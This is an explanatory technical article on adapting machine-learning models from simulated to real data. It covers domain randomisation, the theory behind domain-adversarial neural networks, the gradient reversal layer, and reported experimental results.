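# Domain-Adversarial Training and Meta-Learning for Adapting Models Between Simulated and Real Data

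## Models trained in simulation and used in the real world

Engineers often train a machine-learning model on data from a simulator, a program that imitates part of the world, and then use it on real data. For example, they can train a network to detect pedestrians in rendered streets, or train a robot arm's controller on thousands of simulated grasps before the physical arm attempts one. The model usually performs worse on real data than on simulated data because no simulator reproduces the world exactly.

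Two families of methods try to recover the performance a model loses when it moves from simulation to the real world. Domain-adversarial training teaches a network to produce similar internal features for simulated and real inputs. Meta-learning and continual learning assume that new conditions will differ and prepare the model to adjust to them. The loss has several causes, and a method that addresses one may not help with another.

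### Why simulated data, and what is wrong with it

The most obvious reason to train in simulation is that collecting data on real robots takes a lot of time and equipment. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reports that collecting about 130,000 demonstrations for the robot-control model RT-1 took 13 robots and 17 months. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes a set of 1.7 million simulated demonstrations.

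Simulated examples also come with labels, the correct answers that a model learns to predict. The program placed the cup on the table, so it already has the cup's exact position, which a person would have to measure for every real photograph. A simulated robot can also fall over repeatedly without damage. This helps in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error and training can take millions of attempts, many of them bad. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that current simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors.

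The same survey lists many ways in which simulators are inaccurate, some of which concern appearance. Fast renderers often model an ideal pinhole camera and leave out lens flare, colour fringing and the skew that a rolling shutter gives to moving objects. Simulated sensor noise tends to be a fixed random jitter, while real noise changes with temperature, lighting and motion.

Other differences between simulation and reality come from the physics. Most simulators treat robot links as rigid, reduce contact between surfaces to a few points, and assume that motors deliver torque instantly. They rarely model the battery, although a drop in its voltage reduces the torque a motor can produce. Even when the equations are right, the friction and mass values used in them may be inaccurate.

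Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is how much a given policy's results change between them. A policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into its next action. If $J$ is the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect, the performance gap is $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$. A policy trained in a crude simulator can still work on hardware, while one trained in a detailed simulator can fail because it exploits a small error in the simulated physics.

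### Three kinds of shift

The source domain is the distribution with plentiful labelled data, here usually a simulator. The target domain is the distribution the model has to work on, here usually the real world. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, write $S(x,y)$ and $T(x,y)$ for the source and target distributions over inputs $x$ and labels $y$. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model trains on and the data it meets in use. It helps to ask which factor of $p(x,y)$ has changed, using either $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$.

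Under covariate shift, the input distribution $p(x)$ changes while the correct label for a given input stays the same. For example, if a simulator renders a table in flat grey and the real table is scratched oak, the pixels differ, but the correct label for a cup 30 cm from the edge is 30 cm in both images.

Label shift means that the classes occur in different proportions in simulated and real data. Suppose a factory simulator renders cracked and sound parts equally often, while only one real part in a hundred has a crack. In both domains, a dark line shows up on 90% of cracked parts and 10% of sound ones. In the simulator, a part with a dark line has a crack with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. On the real production line, the probability is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. A model that learned the simulator's odds will therefore flag parts with a dark line as cracked, and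 eleven of every twelve it flags will be sound. A simulator can also make a class too rare. Liu and David (2026) note in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* that simulated data often lacks the rare events of the real world.

Conditional shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Suppose a robot must shove a block so that it slides half a metre and stops. A block released at speed $v$ on a surface with friction coefficient $\mu$ travels $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The correct speed is 1.98 m/s if the simulator has $\mu = 0.4$, but 1.40 m/s if the real surface has $\mu = 0.2$, so a policy trained in the simulator sends the real block one metre. Aljalbout and colleagues give such overshooting as a typical symptom of wrong physical parameters.

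The three kinds of shift between simulated and real data overlap. In the factory, each class looks the same as before, but the best answer for an ambiguous picture has changed. Most transfers in practice involve all three kinds.

Errors in a simulator's appearance and errors in its physics require different data to detect. Unlabeled real photographs will show that the real tables are made of oak. They won't show that the simulated block has the wrong mass or friction, because the block can look identical in both domains. One real push would reveal that error.

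### Sorting the methods by the target data they need

He and Xu describe a transfer problem partly by its target-side budget, meaning the demonstrations, trials, computing and human time available in the target domain. One practical way to sort the methods is by the data part of that budget.

| Data from the target domain | Methods | What the data can supply |
|---|---|---|
| None | Domain randomisation | Nothing; variety in the simulator has to do the work |
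| Unlabelled examples during training | Domain-adversarial training | What real inputs look like |
| A few labelled examples or trials | Co-training, meta-learning | Some correct answers, or the results of some actions |
| A stream of inputs after deployment | Test-time adaptation, continual learning | Current conditions, including later changes |

Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a model on labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Domain-adversarial training does this by learning features that make it hard for a second network to predict which domain each input came from. Co-training fits one model to a mixture of simulated and real examples. Meta-learning trains a model on many tasks or domains so that it can adapt to a new one with little data. Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model using the unlabelled inputs it receives, and continual learning aims to train a model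 on one domain after another without losing earlier abilities.

The categories of simulation-to-real methods overlap. Some robot policies train entirely in simulation, where they learn to estimate the current friction or load from their own recent movements. They need no real-world data during training but rely on it heavily in use. Engineers can also use a few real trials to measure the real system and correct the simulator's parameters, rather than to train the model. This approach, called system identification, is a direct alternative to domain randomisation.

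### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains a model on many randomly varied simulators, in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation. Let $\xi$ stand for all the simulator's settings: textures, lights, camera position, masses, friction. The engineer chooses a distribution $p(\xi)$ and trains the model $f$ to minimise its average loss $\ell$ over it, an objective that Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, write as

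$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid \xi)}\;\ell(f(x), y).$$

The randomised data only need to vary widely enough that real inputs fall within their range, even if they don't resemble real data on average.

The classic demonstration is by Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They wanted a network to estimate the position of a given object, such as a cone or a cube, from one ordinary camera image of a table. They did not try to make the rendered training images realistic. Every surface received a random flat colour, gradient or checker pattern. They also varied the number and position of the lights, moved the camera within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm, and added up to ten irrelevant objects to the table. They trained the network on these images and used no real images of the scene.

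On 480 real webcam pictures, the detectors were off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. This was accurate enough for a robot using the detectors to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, often in heavy clutter.

Tobin and colleagues then removed parts of the training method. With fewer than 1,000 random textures, accuracy on real images fell sharply. Keeping the camera fixed during training raised the error on a lone object from 1.3 to 2.0 cm. Leaving clutter out of training barely affected accuracy on images of a lone object, but raised the error on cluttered images from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Random image noise made almost no difference to accuracy. The clutter result shows most clearly how accuracy falls when the real world contains something outside the randomised range.

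### Randomisation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since extended the idea from locating a cone to controlling whole robots. *MolmoB0T* reports 79.2% success on real pick-and-place tasks for a policy trained only on heavily randomised simulation, against 39.2% for π0.5, a leading policy trained on real robot data. The two policies also differ in architecture. A version of the simulation-trained policy with the same architecture as π0, the predecessor of π0.5, reached 46.5% and clearly beat π0, so simulated data accounts for some of the advantage and model design for a good part of the rest. These tasks involved rigid objects, but soft objects and contact-rich tasks remain hard because simulators model them poorly.

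Policies trained only in simulation have also been used on real humanoid robots. *FetchMan* (2026) describes a policy, trained in more than 150,000 simulated scenes, that walks up to an object and grasps it in 73.3% of real trials in unfamiliar rooms. The policy in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) opened doors up to 31.7% faster than people controlling the same robot remotely.

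Jin and colleagues ran more than 10,000 real trials to find out which factors to randomise in simulation, using a policy that takes camera images and written instructions. Averaged over their five tasks, the real success rate was about 7% with no randomisation and 38% with all five factors randomised. Randomising table height alone gave about 27%, camera position alone 21%, background textures alone 15% and lighting alone 13%. They conclude that varying geometry matters more than varying appearance.

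*VLK* (2026) seems to show the opposite for a walking humanoid, which succeeded 41% of the time without visual randomisation, 48% with varied cameras, 87% with varied lighting and 90% with both. But that test took place in simulation and changed only the lighting and the camera, so it could not measure the effect of table height. Rankings like these depend heavily on which shifts the test includes. Small samples are another problem. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best policy placed a banana on a plate in 50% of real trials when training positions varied over 20 cm and in 40% when they varied over 30 cm, but with ten trials per setting, the difference is one successful trial.

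Wider randomisation ranges can also reduce performance. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) trained policies on a simulated pendulum whose true mass and length the learner did not know, and used a second simulator in place of the real system. Scores were negative, and values nearer zero were better. A policy trained on the engineer's initial guess scored −771. Randomising over the whole plausible range, which included the true values, gave −749, no real improvement. Using ten measured runs of the target system to estimate the mass and length gave −344. Adding a wide random band around that estimate made the score worse again, because a policy that has to work on a wide range of pendulums is mediocre on any particular one.

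Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge that this test favoured measurement, because only two numbers were unknown and the simulator's equations matched the target's exactly. They expect randomisation to be worthwhile when the equations themselves are wrong, because parameter fitting cannot correct that kind of error.

Practitioners have largely settled on combining a more accurate simulator with randomisation. A dominant strategy for walking robots, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), is to improve the simulator using real measurements and then randomise more narrowly, which keeps the policy from becoming too cautious. The humanoid system in *VIRAL* (2025) combines broad visual randomisation with a simulator matched to the robot's real hands and cameras.

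Some real conditions fall outside any sensible randomization range. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with a two-legged robot carrying up to 80% of its own weight or walking on an oiled floor. They used a limited batch of real data to correct a learned model of the robot's dynamics, then retrained the policy inside that model. Unlike randomization alone, this method requires data from the target domain.

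### Measuring how much a method helps

An accuracy figure on real data means little by itself, since the task may have been easy to begin with. Ganin and Lempitsky judge adaptation against two reference points. The source-only baseline is the same model trained on source data without any adaptation. The other is a model trained on target data with the labels revealed, which stands for what one could reach if labelled real data were plentiful. The share of the gap that a method closes is

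$$\frac{\text{adapted} - \text{source-only}}{\text{target-trained} - \text{source-only}}.$$

"Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation" (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2015) tested domain-adversarial training on models that learned from synthetic images and were evaluated on photographs. With digits rendered from computer fonts as the synthetic data, accuracy on photographs of house numbers was 86.65% without adaptation, 90.48% with domain-adversarial training, and 92.44% when the model was trained on labelled photographs instead. Domain-adversarial training therefore closed 66.1% of the gap between no adaptation and training on labelled photographs. On traffic signs, the three accuracies were 74.00%, 88.66% and 99.87%, so it closed 56.7% of the gap.

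The digits improved more as a share of the gap between the two reference points, but the traffic signs gained almost four times as much accuracy, 14.7 points against 3.8. When the reference points are close together, a small change in accuracy is a large share of the gap, so the raw numbers are useful too.

The share can also be negative or exceed 100%. It is negative when adaptation makes the model worse on the target domain, which is called negative transfer. (He and Xu use the term differently, for a model with transferred knowledge that does worse than one trained only on the target with the same target budget.) The share can exceed 100% because the target-trained model is an upper bound only if it had enough labelled data. When Ganin and Lempitsky labelled only 1,280 real traffic signs, a model trained on those, the synthetic signs and the unlabelled photographs beat one trained on the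 1,280 alone.

Studies still use both reference points, the source-only baseline and the model trained on labelled target data. *Investigating Domain Gaps for Indoor 3D Object Detection* (2025) tests ways of adapting detectors that find furniture and other objects in three-dimensional scans, and reports that the adapted detectors still fall far short of one trained on labelled target scans. Robot studies often report only the source-only baseline. The 7% that Jin and colleagues measured without randomisation is one such baseline, but they trained no policy on real demonstrations of the same five tasks, so the share of the gap that their 38% closes is unknown.

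## How domain-adversarial training learns domain-invariant features

When only the simulated images have labels, researchers cannot compute a model's error on the real ones, but they can measure how different the two sets of images are. Learning theorists showed in the 2000s how to use that difference to bound the error on real data. Domain-adversarial training applies this result to a network's features, the numbers it computes from an input before its last layers turn them into an answer.

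### Measuring the distance between two domains

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, measure the distance between two domains with classifiers. Take a family $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers that output 0 or 1 for each input, for instance all linear ones. The $\mathcal{H}$-divergence between the source inputs $D_S$ and the target inputs $D_T$ is

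$$d_{\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) = 2 \sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \left| \Pr_{x \sim D_S}[h(x)=1] - \Pr_{x \sim D_T}[h(x)=1] \right|,$$

where the supremum picks out the classifier with the largest difference. If some classifier in the family outputs 1 for 90% of real images and 20% of simulated ones, the difference is 0.7 and the divergence is at least 1.4. It reaches its maximum of 2 when some classifier separates the domains perfectly. It is 0 when every classifier in the family outputs 1 equally often in both.

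The more familiar variation distance compares the two distributions on every possible set of inputs, not just the sets that a classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can pick out. Ben-David and colleagues reject it because a finite sample is not enough to estimate it accurately and because it counts differences that could never affect a classifier in $\mathcal{H}$.

Anyone can estimate the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence by training a classifier. Label every source example 0 and every target example 1, train a classifier to tell them apart, and call its error rate $e$, with the two domains in equal numbers. Then $e$ is the average of two mistakes:

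$$e = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Pr_S[h=1] + \Pr_T[h=0]\right), \quad\text{so}\quad \Pr_T[h=1] - \Pr_S[h=1] = 1 - 2e.$$

Doubling this gives the proxy $\mathcal{A}$-distance, $2(1-2e)$. The classifier above misclassifies 20% of simulated images and 10% of real ones, so $e = 0.15$ and the distance is 1.4, as before. A classifier that does no better than chance gives a distance of 0.

The proxy tends to underestimate the distance between the domains. Finding the best linear classifier for a set of points is computationally intractable in general, so the trained classifier may miss a difference that another classifier in the family would have found. A low value can mean that the domains are close or that the classifier is poor.

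The divergence also depends on the family of classifiers. Suppose each image has one feature, which equals 0 for every real image and −1 or +1, equally often, for simulated ones. A classifier that compares the feature with a single threshold is wrong at least 25% of the time, so the family of such classifiers has a divergence of 1. A classifier that checks whether the feature lies between −0.5 and 0.5 is never wrong, so any family that contains it has a divergence of 2.

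### The bound on target error

Write $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ for the error of a classifier $h$ on the source and target domains. Ben-David and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \beta + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}}.$$

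The source error $\epsilon_S(h)$ is what ordinary training on simulated data reduces. (If it comes from a finite labelled sample, the bound needs a further sampling term.)

The next term is half the divergence between the domains, measured on $m'$ unlabelled examples from each. It uses a larger family than $\mathcal{H}$, written $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$, whose members output 1 exactly where two classifiers from $\mathcal{H}$ disagree. In the one-feature example, thresholds at −0.5 and +0.5 agree on every simulated image and disagree on every real one. Both fit the labelled simulated images equally well, so those images cannot be used to tell which threshold is right for the real ones. Here the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence is 2, so this term is 1 and the bound is uninformative, because no error rate can exceed 1.

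The best joint error, $\beta$, is the lowest value of $\epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_T(h)$ that any single classifier in the family can reach. If $\beta$ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both domains, so we cannot expect training on the source to produce a good classifier for the target. Measuring $\beta$ requires target labels, which are not available in unsupervised domain adaptation, so in practice people assume $\beta$ is small.

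The last term accounts for the limited sample. It shrinks as $m'$ increases and grows with the VC dimension $d$, which measures how flexible the family is.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest joint error. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a target input, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $\epsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\epsilon_T(h^*)$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on the target. By the definition of the divergence, that rate exceeds the rate of disagreement on the source by at most $\frac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$. On the source, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most $\epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, with $\beta = \epsilon_S(h^*) + \epsilon_T(h^*)$.

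The bound is nearly useless as a numerical guarantee. Ben-David and colleagues ran experiments on Amazon product reviews, using linear classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601 and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000 reviews and $\delta = 0.05$, the sampling term alone is about 9.7, while no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take roughly a hundred million reviews from each domain. But the bound is still useful for identifying which quantities to track, and in the same experiments, target error was higher when the source domain was further from the target by the proxy measure.

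An earlier experiment shows why both the source error and the divergence have to be low. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), took a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, trained it on 100 sentences from the Wall Street Journal and tested it on biomedical abstracts. They compared three ways of representing each word:

| Representation of the words | Training loss on news | Proxy $\mathcal{A}$-distance | Error on biomedical text |
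|---|---|---|---|
| Original features, about 3 million | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection to 200 numbers | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning, 200 numbers | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

A distance of 1.796 means that a classifier could separate news from biomedical text with about 5% error. After the random projection, its error was about 44%, so the features were nearly domain-invariant. But they had also lost most of what distinguishes a noun from a verb, and the target error more than doubled. Structural correspondence learning, which describes words by how often they occur alongside features common in both kinds of text, made the domains just as hard to separate but kept most of the useful information.

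Invariance alone is easy to achieve, since a network that outputs the same number for every input has a divergence of 0. The 2006 paper suggested an algorithm to reduce the divergence and the source error together.

### The three parts of a DANN

Two reports of such an algorithm for neural networks came out in 2014, one by Ganin and Lempitsky and one by Ajakan, Germain and colleagues. The second, a workshop report titled *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks*, gave the method its name, usually shortened to DANN. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2016) combined the two into a full account. Researchers still adapt the idea to new kinds of data. For example, *Bridging simulation and reality in subsurface radar-based sensing* (2025) applies adversarial learning to simulated and real radar measurements.

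A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) has three parts. The feature extractor $G_f$, with parameters $\theta_f$, turns an input into features. The label predictor $G_y$, with parameters $\theta_y$, turns the features into a prediction for the task, such as which digit a picture shows. The domain classifier $G_d$, with parameters $\theta_d$, is needed only during training. It takes the same features and outputs the probability $p$ that the input came from the target domain.

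The label loss $L_y$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the label predictor gives to the correct answer. Only source examples contribute to it, because only they have labels. The domain loss uses every example, since everyone knows which images came from the simulator. With domain label $d = 0$ for source and $d = 1$ for target, it is

$$L_d = -\left[d \log p + (1-d)\log(1-p)\right].$$

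Write $\bar L_y$ for the average label loss over the source examples, and $\bar L_d^S$ and $\bar L_d^T$ for the average domain loss over the source and target examples. Ganin and colleagues combine them into

$$E = \bar L_y - \lambda\left(\bar L_d^S + \bar L_d^T\right).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the domain loss counts. Training looks for a saddle point, a setting $(\theta_f^*, \theta_y^*, \theta_d^*)$ where no change to $\theta_f$ and $\theta_y$ alone would lower $E$ and no change to $\theta_d$ alone would raise it:

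$$E(\theta_f^*,\theta_y^*,\theta_d) \;\le\; E(\theta_f^*,\theta_y^*,\theta_d^*) \;\le\; E(\theta_f,\theta_y,\theta_d^*).$$

Because the domain loss has a minus sign in front of it, the domain classifier makes $E$ large by making its own loss small, that is, by getting better at recognising the domain. The feature extractor makes $E$ small by keeping the label loss low and the domain loss high. Written as gradient steps with learning rate $\mu$, this becomes

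$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right), \qquad \theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \mu\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_y}, \qquad \theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \mu\lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_d}.$$

The label predictor and domain classifier each take gradient descent steps on their own loss. Only the feature extractor takes gradient ascent steps on the domain loss.

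The domain classifier has to keep learning throughout training. If it stopped at a rule that calls an input real whenever a certain feature is positive, the feature extractor could make it wrong on every input by giving real inputs negative values and simulated inputs positive ones. The domains would be exactly as far apart as before, and a classifier that kept training would soon learn the opposite rule. If the two feature distributions coincide, no classifier can do better than outputting 0.5 for every input, which gives a cross-entropy loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ per example.

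Domain-adversarial training follows the theory only loosely in places. The domain classifier stands in for the best classifier in a family, but if it is poorly trained, it will make the domains look close when they are not. Ganin and colleagues require the family to contain every function that the label predictor could compute. Ganin and Lempitsky, working with the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence, make the stronger requirement that it can represent the disagreement between any two label predictors. They suggest building the domain classifier from two copies of the label predictor followed by a small network that learns to compare them. In their experiments, they used an ordinary classifier with two hidden layers of 1,024 units for most tasks and acknowledged that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. The theorem also treats the features as fixed, whereas training changes them, and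 $\beta$ can grow as they change.

In robotics, "adversarial training" can also mean generating difficult training data to make a policy robust. Aljalbout and colleagues use the term this way and list domain adaptation separately, as a way to reduce the perception gap.

### The gradient reversal layer

Deep-learning software normally computes the gradient of one total loss with respect to every parameter and moves each parameter a small step against its gradient. Backpropagation computes these gradients layer by layer, starting at the loss and working back through the network. Training a DANN requires the opposite sign in only one place, where the gradient of the domain loss reaches the feature extractor.

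Ganin and Lempitsky solved this by putting an extra layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. On the way forward, the gradient reversal layer passes the features on unchanged. On the way back, it multiplies the gradient by a negative number:

$$R_\lambda(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x}, \qquad \frac{dR_\lambda}{d\mathbf{x}} = -\lambda\mathbf{I}.$$

The gradient reversal layer is called a "pseudo-function" because no real function can act as the identity in the forward pass and reverse the gradient in the backward pass, since the derivative of the identity is $+\mathbf{I}$. It works because the software lets a programmer specify the forward and backward computations separately. In dalib, a code library for domain adaptation, the backward computation is a single line that negates the incoming gradient and multiplies it by a coefficient.

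One step with small numbers shows the effect. Let the features be a single number $z$ and the domain classifier be $p = \sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A real input, with domain label 1, has $z = 2$. The classifier gives it a probability of $\sigma(2) = 0.881$ of being real, which is correct and fairly confident. For this loss, the gradient with respect to $z$ is

$$\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial z} = p - d = 0.881 - 1 = -0.119.$$

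Ordinary gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a step size of 1 would raise $z$ to 2.119 and the probability to 0.893, making the domain easier to recognise. The reversal layer changes the gradient from −0.119 to +0.119, so descent lowers $z$ to 1.881 and the probability to 0.868.

Now take a simulated input with $z = -1$ and domain label 0. The classifier gives it $\sigma(-1) = 0.269$, and the gradient is $+0.269$. After reversal, descent raises $z$ to −0.731. The two inputs started 3 apart and are now 2.61 apart. (In a real network the features do not move directly. The gradient carries on to the weights that produced them, and changing the weights moves the features.)

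The same backward pass also provides the gradients that improve the domain classifier. If the classifier has a weight $u$, currently 1, then $p = \sigma(uz)$. The gradient for $u$ is $(p-d)z$, which is −0.238 for the real input and −0.269 for the simulated one. These gradients don't pass through the reversal layer, so descent raises $u$ and makes the classifier better at telling the domains apart using the features from before the update.

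For a simulated input, the label loss also contributes to the gradient on the features. Suppose its gradient on the second input is $+0.4$, meaning that a lower $z$ would help the label predictor. The total gradient is then $0.4 - 0.269\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ this is 0.131, so $z$ still falls, but more slowly than it would without the domain classifier. At $\lambda = 2$ it is −0.138, so $z$ rises. Real inputs have no labels, so their features get a gradient only from the domain loss and can end up among simulated features of the wrong class.

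The example also shows that the gradient is smallest for the features that most need to change. At $z = 6$ the domain classifier is almost certain, and the gradient shrinks to −0.0025. For this reason *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) replaces the reversal layer with two losses minimised in turn.

### Plus or minus: the sign of the domain loss

The objective $E$ subtracts the domain loss, but a program with a reversal layer has to add it. The total loss in such a program is

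$$\tilde E = \bar L_y + \lambda\left(\tilde L_d^S + \tilde L_d^T\right),$$

where $\tilde L_d^S$ and $\tilde L_d^T$ are the same average domain losses, computed on features that have passed through a layer that multiplies the gradient by −1. The domain classifier sits after the layer, receives the gradient $+\lambda\,\partial L_d/\partial\theta_d$ and learns to recognise the domains. The feature extractor sits before it and receives $-\lambda\,\partial L_d/\partial\theta_f$. These are the updates given above.

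Equation 18 of the 2016 journal paper, which defines this loss, has a minus sign where there should be a plus. The minus conflicts with the paper's own updates in equations 13 to 15, and implementing it as printed would train both the features and the domain classifier in the wrong direction. With $\lambda = 1$ and the real input at $z = 2$, subtracting the loss turns its gradient into $+0.119$, the reversal layer turns that back into $-0.119$, and descent raises $z$ to 2.119, as if there were no reversal. The domain classifier's weight $u$ would get a gradient of $+0.238$ and fall, so the classifier would get worse.

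Equation 9 of the 2014 version by Ganin and Lempitsky has the correct plus sign. Another library of adaptation methods, pytorch-ada, also uses a plus sign. It passes the features through a reversal layer, then computes the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the domain loss. The minus in the journal paper was probably carried over from $E$, where it is correct because $E$ has no reversal layer.

### Raising λ during training

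At the start of training the domain classifier has random weights, so its gradient says little about how the domains differ. Pushing the features along it would add noise while the label predictor is still learning the task. Ganin and colleagues therefore start $\lambda$ at 0 and raise it towards 1:

$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1+\exp(-10p)} - 1,$$

where $p$ now stands for the fraction of training completed. The weight rises quickly. It is 0.46 after a tenth of training, 0.76 after a fifth and 0.99 at the halfway point. They did not tune the schedule and used the constant 10 in all their experiments.

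This $\lambda$ applies only to the feature extractor. The domain classifier's updates use $\lambda = 1$ throughout, so that it learns as fast as the label predictor. It can then train on the features from the beginning, before its gradient has much effect on them.

The placement of $\lambda$ in the code determines whether the domain classifier trains at full speed. It does if $\lambda$ is the coefficient inside the reversal layer, as in dalib. If $\lambda$ multiplies the whole domain loss, as in pytorch-ada, the classifier's gradients shrink along with the feature extractor's. Adam, the default optimiser in pytorch-ada, largely cancels this difference by rescaling the steps for each parameter, but plain gradient descent would not. By default, pytorch-ada also trains on the task alone for the first 10 of 50 epochs (passes through the data), so its domain classifier does not start learning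 until the eleventh.

Later work also raised $\lambda$ gradually. *Image-Text Multi-Modal Representation Learning by Adversarial Backpropagation* (2016), which uses the method to make image and text features indistinguishable, reports trying many schedules and finding this one the best. *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (2019) keeps $\lambda$ at 0 for a set number of steps and then raises it linearly. This adds two settings that have to be found by search, the length of the delay and the length of the rise.

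### What the 2016 experiments found

Ganin and colleagues first tested a small network on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. The source had 300 labelled points, and the target was a similar unlabelled set rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units classified the source correctly but made mistakes on the target, while a DANN of the same size classified both sets perfectly. Many of the ordinary network's hidden units also roughly detected the rotation, and domain-adversarial training removed most of that pattern.

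They then tested the DANN on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. The task was to predict whether a review was positive after training on one type of product and testing on another, which gives twelve pairs. Each run used 2,000 labelled source reviews and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews. The DANN beat an otherwise identical network on nine pairs, lost on two and tied on one. Ganin and colleagues call this significantly better, based on a test that gives a 0.87 probability that the DANN is superior, but average accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.3%.

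Combining the DANN with an existing method, marginalised stacked denoising autoencoders, gave a larger gain. These autoencoders learn features by reconstructing reviews from corrupted copies, using unlabelled text from both domains. Their features raised the ordinary network's average accuracy to 80.3%, and using a DANN on those features raised it to 81.3%.

The proxy $\mathcal{A}$-distances for these features don't follow the accuracies. To avoid relying on the DANN's own domain classifier, Ganin and colleagues trained new linear classifiers on each kind of feature. The DANN's features had lower distances than the raw reviews or the ordinary network's features. The autoencoder's features had higher distances than the raw reviews, although they improved accuracy far more. Ganin and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to contradict the theory. The result is consistent with the bound, which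 is only an upper limit, because a better representation can lower the source error or $\beta$ while the divergence rises.

The image experiments used larger shifts between domains. One pair was MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and MNIST-M, the same digits blended into patches of colour photographs. Another pair had about 500,000 synthetic digits as the source, rendered from Windows fonts with varied positions, colours and blur, and the Street View House Numbers (SVHN) photographs as the target. A third used 100,000 synthetic traffic signs in 43 classes, with 31,367 unlabelled photographs for adaptation. For each pair, the networks had two or three convolutional layers, and half of every training batch came from each domain.

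| Source → target | Source-only | DANN | Trained on target | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic digits → SVHN | 86.74% | 91.09% | 92.20% | 79.7% |
| Synthetic signs → real signs | 79.00% | 88.65% | 99.80% | 46.4% |
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.25% | 76.66% | 95.96% | 55.8% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.90% | 73.85% | 99.42% | 42.6% |

For the synthetic digits, the share of the gap closed is $(91.09 - 86.74)/(92.20 - 86.74) = 4.35/5.46$, or 79.7%. About a third of the errors disappeared. (For MNIST-M the paper prints 52.9%, but its own accuracies give 55.8%.)

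In the 2014 version, adaptation closed 56.7% of the gap on traffic signs, ten points more than in the later version, although the adapted accuracy was almost the same. The difference comes from the source-only baseline, which was five points lower in 2014. How much adaptation seems to help depends a lot on how well the baseline was trained.

Ganin and colleagues also tested subspace alignment, which finds the main directions of variation in each domain's features and maps one set onto the other. They gave it an advantage by choosing its most important setting to maximise accuracy on the target test data. It still scored 86.44% on house numbers, slightly less than a model with no adaptation, and 81.65% on traffic signs.

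Domain-adversarial training had little room to improve accuracy when the domains were already similar. On a standard set of office objects in 31 categories, accuracy rose only from 96.1% to 96.4% when going from photographs by a good digital camera to webcam pictures. It rose from 64.2% to 73.0% when going from Amazon product photographs to webcam pictures, the hardest of the three pairs tested. The networks were first trained on a large collection of photographs, since the office set was too small to train a deep network from scratch.

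DANN improved transfer from SVHN (house numbers) to MNIST (handwritten digits) but failed in the other direction. Adapting a network from SVHN to MNIST raised its accuracy by 19 percentage points. A network trained on MNIST classified about 25% of SVHN digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing, and domain-adversarial training did not improve on that. Ganin and colleagues knew of no unsupervised method at the time that worked for transfer from MNIST to SVHN.

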